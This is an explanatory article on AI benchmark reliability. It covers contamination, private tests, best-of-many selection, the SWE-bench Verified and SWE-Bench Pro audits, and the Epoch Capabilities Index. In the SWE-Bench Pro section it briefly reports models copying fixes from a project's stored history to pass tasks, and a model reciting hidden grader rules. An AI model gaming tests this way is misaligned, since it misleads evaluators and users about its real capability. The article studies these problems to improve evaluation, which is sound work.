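A model may have been trained on a test published after its stated cutoff date. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports testing Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a cutoff of January 2025, on the International Physics Olympiad of July 2025. The paper warns that it would be too optimistic to rule out contamination. Companies often build several releases on one pre-trained model and update only the post-training. Google released this model in February 2026, seven months after the exam, so the exam problems could have entered the post-training data.

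Exams also vary in difficulty from year to year. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of those from 2025, which came out after its cutoff. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, but it correctly answered every new problem that it finished. The researchers concluded that the new problems were harder or less familiar, and that the model had not relied on memorised answers. Still, having seen a problem before might help a model finish, so this result does not fully separate difficulty from memory. The 2025 set also had only 30 problems.

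*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) uses questions from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, all leading models in 2025, scored 4 to 5 points lower on the 2025 exam than on those from 2019 to 2024. The 2025 set has 190 questions, so a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.7 points, and these drops could be due to chance.

The evidence was somewhat stronger for mathematical proofs. According to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better, by 14.4%, on competition problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. But this pattern held for all three models only on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the results on some other competitions were mixed or reversed.

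### Private questions and how they get out

Testers can keep their questions off the web. The makers of Financial Touchstone, a test about companies' annual reports, did so until its formal release. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used the test to compare twenty models. For its Real-SWE coding test, Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), at 38.8%. Private material is expensive, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Each model attempted every task several times, but if Claude Fable 5.1 tended to succeed or fail at the same tasks each time, the standard error of its score could be as high as 15 points.

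Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes or reproduce the results. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. The design includes what the test should measure, how its makers validated it and why the scores support the makers' claims. Their example is the SAT, an American college admissions test. Its publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

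Keeping a test secret from a language model is hard because the company that runs the model can store every question testers send to its API. Scale AI's private leaderboard, SEAL, therefore excludes models that may already have seen its prompts this way. The GSM1k researchers also had to send their questions to companies. They believed that providers typically do not train on such data, but held back a few problems in case they were wrong. They promised to publish the whole test by June 2025, after which it could enter training data like any other public test.

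The organisers of ARC-AGI divide their questions according to this risk. The first two versions consist of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The organisers publish some puzzles, use a "semi-private" set to test commercial models available only through an API, and keep a fully private set for competition entries that run without internet access. The third version uses small interactive games, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) cites reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on it in the summer of 2026.

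Like any test set, a fully private one becomes less reliable as it is reused. The organisers used the same 100 private puzzles in every competition from 2020 to 2024 and returned thousands of scores to entrants.

Comparing scores on public and private questions can help reveal a leak. Half of MMLU-CF's 20,000 questions are public, and the other half, of similar difficulty, are private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both halves in 2024. If later models do better on the public half, those questions have probably leaked into their training data. The comparison would miss a leak that affected both halves equally.

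Sometimes the company whose model is being tested already has the questions. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This became widely known only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the test. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI also withheld some problems from OpenAI. A company that keeps such a promise might still use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Comparing scores on the withheld problems with scores on the rest can reveal an advantage from either training or choosing versions this way, if enough problems were withheld.

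The people who run a test can also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI sells training data to AI companies, and Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble the tasks in Scale AI's private tests. Customers' models could then gain an advantage even if no one leaks a question.

A test hidden from a model during an evaluation may still have appeared in its training data. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work at a computer's command line, grades results with rules that do not appear in the instructions. In one task, the agent has to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grader checks, although nobody had given it those ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that in ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, the model stated apparent hidden rules on nine, and its predecessor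 did so on one.

### Picking the best of many versions

A company can inflate its score on a fresh test by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and ranks the models by users' votes. Users write the prompts, so there is no fixed answer key to memorise. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Truong and colleagues write that Meta reportedly published only the strongest and withheld the others.

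Suppose that 27 variants are equally good, and that each score differs from the true value by an independent, normally distributed error. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the chance that one score is less than $z$ standard errors above the true value. The chance that all 27 scores are below that point is $\Phi(z)^{27}$. Setting this to one half gives

$$\Phi(z) = 0.5^{1/27} \approx 0.975, \qquad z \approx 1.95.$$

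So the best of the 27 scores is at least 1.95 standard errors too high half the time, and about 2.0 too high on average. If each variant had a true score of 80% and was tested on its own set of 500 questions, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the best variant would score about 83.6% on average. The excess would be smaller if all the variants were tested on the same questions, because an unusually easy set would raise every score together.

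In practice some variants are better than others, so the company may also be choosing a better model. Testing the winner again on new questions or with new votes would show how much of its lead was luck.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to Chatbot Arena's data. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A company with more of the data can learn more about what the site's users ask and prefer.

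### Problems nobody has solved

If nobody has solved a problem, there is no published answer for a model to memorise. A correct solution is strong evidence that the model did not just recall it, although it may have combined known methods. *Gödel Test* (2025) tested GPT-5 on five fairly easy new conjectures, and the model produced nearly correct proofs for three. Its failed proofs of the other two looked convincing at first, so someone still has to check the proofs.

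Models have since solved far more. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that three of the manuscripts had a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026), which works on computer-checked mathematics.

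Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. If it had tried only 400, the same 372 results would have meant a success rate of 93%. The number of attempts does not affect whether a proof is correct, but we need it to estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem. The 9% figure counts partial progress as success and applies only to problems like those OpenAI chose.

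Open problems also make an awkward benchmark. They vary widely in difficulty, and nobody knows in advance which ones a model could solve. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can train on it.

The tester may also not know that an unpublished answer exists. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there, which had shared that work with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the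 search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). If so, Claude did not get the finding from the Copenhagen team's conversations, and two groups may have found the same thing independently. It would still be unclear how much of the search Claude directed itself, which depends on the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents.

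## What two audits found in the SWE-bench coding tests

Keeping a test's questions secret does not make its scores reliable if the marking is wrong. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It found many tasks in both tests that could mark a correct answer as wrong, and it also found that models had seen some of the answers to Verified.

### How a software fix becomes a test question

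Open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub keep public records of reported problems and the code changes that fixed them. *SWE-bench* (2023) turned 2,294 of these fixes into tasks. The model is given the project's code from before the fix and must repair it. The grader then runs two groups of unit tests on the repair. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code, and show whether the repair has broken anything else. The model must pass both groups without seeing either. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

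Programmers wrote most of these tests to check a particular fix, so a different but equally good fix may fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user had reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a model had to make the library warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not read.

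OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a severe problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, 68.3% failed the screening. OpenAI built the 500-task SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could and picking the rest at random. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

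### The February 2026 audit

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

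In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a diagram tool in the pylint project read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original programmer wrote but the task description does not mention. A model that solves the problem still fails if it gives the function another name.

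In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, one fix to the mathematics library sympy dealt with three separate problems in the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI's estimate that 5 to 10% of tasks are faulty comes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), which examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 35% and OpenAI's 59.4%. The two teams looked at different selections of hard tasks, and they probably also disagreed about how much a programmer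 should be able to guess.

Both teams concentrated on tasks that models failed, so they had little chance of finding tests that accept wrong answers. The SWE-ABS project looked for such tests by writing stricter ones. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), the stricter tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank. If a model had passed 400 of the 500 tasks and lost a fifth of those passes, its score would fall from 80% to 64%. A published score on Verified can therefore be too low because some tests are too strict and too high because others are too lax, and the two errors need not cancel out.

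### Models that knew the fixes

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the task, the original fix and the tests, and 15 turns to vary its questions. One language model judged how much task-specific detail the answers contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the solution. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples.

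All three models recovered details of some original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from the deleted lines word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2's example is a little weaker because its prompt included part of the problem report, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could work out most of the fix from that, but GPT-5.2 also reproduced a check for a missing password, which that part of the report did not mention.

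This is strong evidence that the models had trained on those fixes or on close copies. Such exposure was likely, since the projects are popular and public, and half of the tasks date from 2020 or earlier. But we can't tell from it how much the exposure raised their scores, because OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, and a model that can recite a fix might have solved the task without having seen it. If training data explained all 31 of the near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, that would account for 6.2 points of its score, but exposure may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

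OpenAI nevertheless concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it. Anthropic's results suggest otherwise. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model's SWE-bench gains persisted however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks the model might have memorised. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a filter can miss tasks that a model learned from but cannot recite.

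### The replacement and the second audit

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, made by Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, drew 1,865 problems from 41 code projects, and 731 of the problems are public. Scale AI's launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), says the public problems come from projects whose licences require anyone who reuses the code to share it on the same terms, which Scale AI thought would discourage companies from training on it. It also says that people rewrote each problem description and added a list of requirements to specify the behaviour the tests check. OpenAI's probing had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

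At the launch in September 2025, GPT-5 had the best score on the public tasks, 23.3%. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 gives the same figure, as an average over five trials.

OpenAI ran an automated filter over the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731 tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space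 where the hidden test expects two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it and did not name a replacement.

Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. Other audits also found many faults:

| Audit | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datacurve, May 2026 | Models' attempts at 30 random tasks | About a third of the pass or fail verdicts were wrong |
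| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 119 tasks with publicly reported problems | Revised 102, including 75 because the tests were too narrow |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, October 2026 | All 731 public tasks | Repaired 391 and removed 89 |

Datacurve's result appears in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) adds that Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each. Datacurve makes the rival test DeepSWE, so it had a reason to look for faults in Pro. *TestJack* (2026) found faults in DeepSWE too, reporting that the instructions for 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks left out information needed to determine what counts as a correct solution.

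*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 66% of the tasks, about twice the share that OpenAI called broken. Its own audits had flagged only 200 tasks, so many of the repairs probably fixed smaller defects.

### What a score of 80.3% could mean

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 passes were on broken ones.

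Lax tests could explain some of these. The engineers considered 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, broken mainly because the tests check too little, so a model can pass with an incomplete fix. But even if the model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks that the engineers considered broken mainly for other reasons. Using the agents' figures, that minimum is 26.

Some of those passes could be good guesses. Projects tend to name functions and word error messages in consistent ways, so a model that reads enough of the code may choose the name a hidden test expects. The auditors may also have been too strict about what a programmer could infer. The model may instead have got the answer from its training data or the test environment. In its launch announcement for GPT-5.5, OpenAI noted evidence that models had memorised parts of Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that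 ranks AI models, dropped the test in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's stored history.

Models with very different levels of skill can get the same total score. Suppose the engineers are right about all 249 broken tasks. One model could reach 587 by solving all 482 sound tasks and passing 105 broken ones. Another could pass all 249 broken tasks and solve only 338 of the sound ones, or 70%. Both would score 80.3%.

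Scores have since risen. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that collects published results, lists 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is about 680 passes, so the model passed at least 149 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, and at least 198 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken.

Verified shows the same pattern. Claude Mythos 5 passed 95.5% of its tasks, or about 478, but at most 418 are free of the flaws OpenAI found. The model must therefore have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI had described as "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human". Either many of these tasks were easier than the reviewers thought, or the model had information that was not in the tasks.

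### What a leaderboard reader cannot check

The auditors compared each task's description with its hidden tests and original fix, and read transcripts of the models' attempts. The tasks and fixes are public, so anyone could repeat part of this work, but the second audit took 1,430 reviews, with five engineers on each of 286 tasks. The transcripts are harder to get. OpenAI could read GPT-5.2's reasoning about edit_only because GPT-5.2 is its own model. Someone who saw only the finished code could have told that the model used the right parameter, but not that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django.

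With a list of the tasks a model passed and a list of the tasks the auditors judged broken, a reader could work out the model's score on the sound tasks alone. OpenAI released its developers' ratings when it created Verified, but Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that it did not publish task-by-task labels from either later audit. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements, the checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE but disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

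OpenAI also competes with the companies whose scores it was calling into question, and it stood to gain if people stopped using Pro. When it withdrew its support for the test, Claude Mythos 5 had scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%. Artificial Analysis had by then replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. That change raised OpenAI's programming agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, past Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8. This conflict of interest is a reason to want the labels, but a weak reason to doubt the main finding, because the makers of V2 also found defects across much of the test, and OpenAI had also criticised Verified, which it had helped to create.

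## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Even a test with no leaks or marking errors stops being useful once models get good enough at it. Epoch AI publishes scores on three mathematics tests of very different difficulty. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems modeled on the AIME competition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath. Neither GSM8K nor FrontierMath could have tracked the progress between these two models, because GPT-4 was already near the top on GSM8K and GPT-4o still scored about zero on FrontierMath in late 2024.

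A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. Faulty questions can also make scores level off below 100%. To follow progress for longer than a few years, researchers have to combine several tests.

### Placing models and tests on the same scale

Schools had this problem long before AI developers did, because students who sit different exams still need comparable marks. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea to whole benchmarks. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

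$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Because $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

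The formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only the easier one and scores 27%. Model B scores 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one, and model C takes only the harder test and scores 73%. With this slope, a score of 73% puts a model 10 points above a test's difficulty, and 27% puts it 10 points below. Model B is 10 points above the easier test and 10 below the harder one, so the tests are 20 points apart. That puts C 40 points above A. If no model had taken both tests, we could not tell how far apart the tests were.

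In practice the slopes are also unknown, and they matter a good deal. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have the same difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

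The last row follows from the formula. A score of 80% requires $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39, and a score of 20% requires −1.39, so the capabilities that produce these two scores differ by $2.77/\alpha_b$.

*A benchmark is a sensor* interprets a benchmark's difficulty as the capability level where it is most sensitive, and its slope as how narrow its sensitive range is. At each benchmark's midpoint, the expected score rises by about 5 percentage points per ECI point on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML. Far above the midpoint, WeirdML is more sensitive. Between ECI 169 and 174, its expected score rises by about 4 percentage points in total, while ARC-AGI's rises by less than half a percentage point because it is almost fully saturated.

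### How Epoch AI calculates the index

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for 14 mostly older ones, such as MMLU and GSM8K. The index leaves out models released before 2023 because too few scores exist for them.

Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, 70% becomes $(70-25)/75$, or 60%. Epoch AI also corrects for known errors in the tests. The first version of FrontierMath had faults in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest possible score was 57%, and a score of 27% becomes 47%. This correction assumes that models always fail faulty questions. That assumption would not hold on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI counted 82 flawed tasks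 and the same correction would turn Claude Mythos 5's 95.5% into 114%.

If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. This suits an index of capability, but it slightly favours models tested in many configurations, for the same reason that the best of Meta's 27 variants would look better than it was.

The index includes a model only if it has at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is compatible with a wide range of capabilities.

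Epoch AI then uses Bayesian statistics to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The calculation starts from wide ranges of possible values and finds which combinations would make the observed scores likely. This gives a distribution of plausible capabilities for each model. The published ECI is the average of that distribution, with an interval containing its middle 90%.

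The calculation also needs a rule for how far real scores scatter around the expected score, $\mu$. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\,\nu_b,\ (1-\mu)\,\nu_b\big), \qquad \nu_b = \frac{1-4s_b^2}{4s_b^2}.$$

The noise level $s_b$ is the standard deviation of scores on benchmark $b$ when the expected score is 50%. At an expected score of $\mu$, the standard deviation is $2s_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. If the noise level is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. The calculation estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark from the data, so an erratic benchmark has less influence on the result.

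### Why the scale has no natural zero or unit

$C_m$ and $D_b$ enter the formula only through their difference, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave them the same. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, and both have to be chosen, as they were for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

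Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no error margins because they define the scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.1, a close relative of GPT-5, between 148.6 and 150.8, and LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, between 85.6 and 103.4.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a model with a score of 160 is not twice as capable as one with 80. Ratios of gaps between scores are meaningful, because they stay the same whatever zero and unit the scale uses. For example, a model at 174 is 1.2 times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

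Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. In the formula, a 10-point gain always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by $e^{10\alpha_b}$, which is about 8 for ARC-AGI and 2 for WeirdML. The scale's linearity depends on the S-shaped curve being the right one. A differently shaped curve could stretch one part of the scale relative to another, which might bend a straight trend line.

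A model's score can change even if nobody retests the model, because all the scores are calculated together and each new result is added to that calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 149.97 in the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page later listed it as 152.

### How fast the best models have improved

The index grew out of a study funded by Google DeepMind and conducted by researchers there and at Epoch AI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used least squares to fit the same formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. They set the scale's zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, and set that test's slope to 1.

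The calculation did not use release dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose in a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). This is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (at 1.81) and GPT-5, are about 0.84 units apart, which equals 20 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 ECI points a year.

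To give the units a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates these. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The result was

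$$\text{time horizon} = \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58),$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.85, which means that the line accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

By this formula, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. The figure of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because any two measures that rise steadily over the years will be strongly correlated. The current index also includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, so some agreement is now built in.

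Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-holding reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and another to the record holders among other models. The reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for the others. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, another Epoch AI analysis, found a 90% acceleration starting in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out. Ho and colleagues also found a break in the trend that spring, but when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. So the acceleration is more certain than its date, and its cause is hard to establish from the index alone.

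Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week after Fable 5.2 and roughly tied with it. Hong (2026) confirms in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models lead the index, although neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

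The trend of 14 points a year predicted a score of about 168 for mid-November, and the Epoch AI forecast had a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is therefore about five months ahead of the trend, at the very top of the interval. However, the forecast used data from September, and the scale has changed slightly since then. The page that now gives Opus 4.5 a score of 152 lists the highest score of any model as 173. Two strong models released a week apart suggest that the slope has changed again, but several more record holders would be needed to show it.

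### One number or several

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. The agreement between benchmarks gives this assumption some support. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model that is good at science questions is usually good at programming too. Part of this agreement probably comes from comparing old models with new ones, which are better at nearly everything. Rankings may agree much less among models released in the same month.

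The formula also predicts individual scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report an average $R^2$ of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI examined this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which models differ most, then a second combination that is uncorrelated with the first. According to Ho and colleagues, two components explained most of the variation, and the first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because models that score high on it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.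 Two models with the same ECI can therefore differ considerably on the task a particular customer cares about.

Epoch AI partly deals with this by publishing separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

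A more thorough solution is to give each model several abilities:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{bk}\,C_{mk} - d_b\Big).$$

Here $C_{mk}$ is model $m$'s level of ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that ability, and $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. Such a formula can describe a model that is better than another at coding but worse at vision. It could also include people. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and GPQA's science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both people and models.

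But the abilities in this formula are not unique. If "coding" and "vision" explain a set of scores, then "coding plus vision" and "coding minus vision" explain them equally well. Analysts have to add assumptions to choose between such descriptions, and with most of the scores missing, the result can depend heavily on those assumptions. Even if an analysis gave a clear answer, its statistical factors might not be real abilities.

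### Scales based on training computation and task demands

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used a similar idea to make predictions. They used about 100 public models rather than training a series of small ones, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4. They reduced the models' benchmark scores to a few underlying capabilities. They assumed that these capabilities rise in proportion to the logarithm of training computation within a family of models, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability.

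With this approach, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which made them predictable from small models.

The ECI makes no assumption about computation, so it can include models whose makers keep that figure secret. Researchers can still bring computation in afterwards. Ho and colleagues fitted the line

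$$C_m = k\log F_m + b,$$

where $F_m$ is the computation used to train the model, $k$ is the gain in capability from more of it, and $b$ is the quality of the training methods. From three families of Llama models they estimated $k$ at 0.168, and they found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. Reaching a fixed level of capability would then take $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, times less computation each year. The estimates for the separate families ranged so widely that the true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

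All these methods infer a test's difficulty from how well models do on it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues instead rate the questions themselves. They wrote 18 scoring guides for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or attention to details scattered through a text. A language model used the guides to rate every question in a collection of 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then plotted the success rates of 15 models against the level of each demand. They define a model's ability on a demand as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

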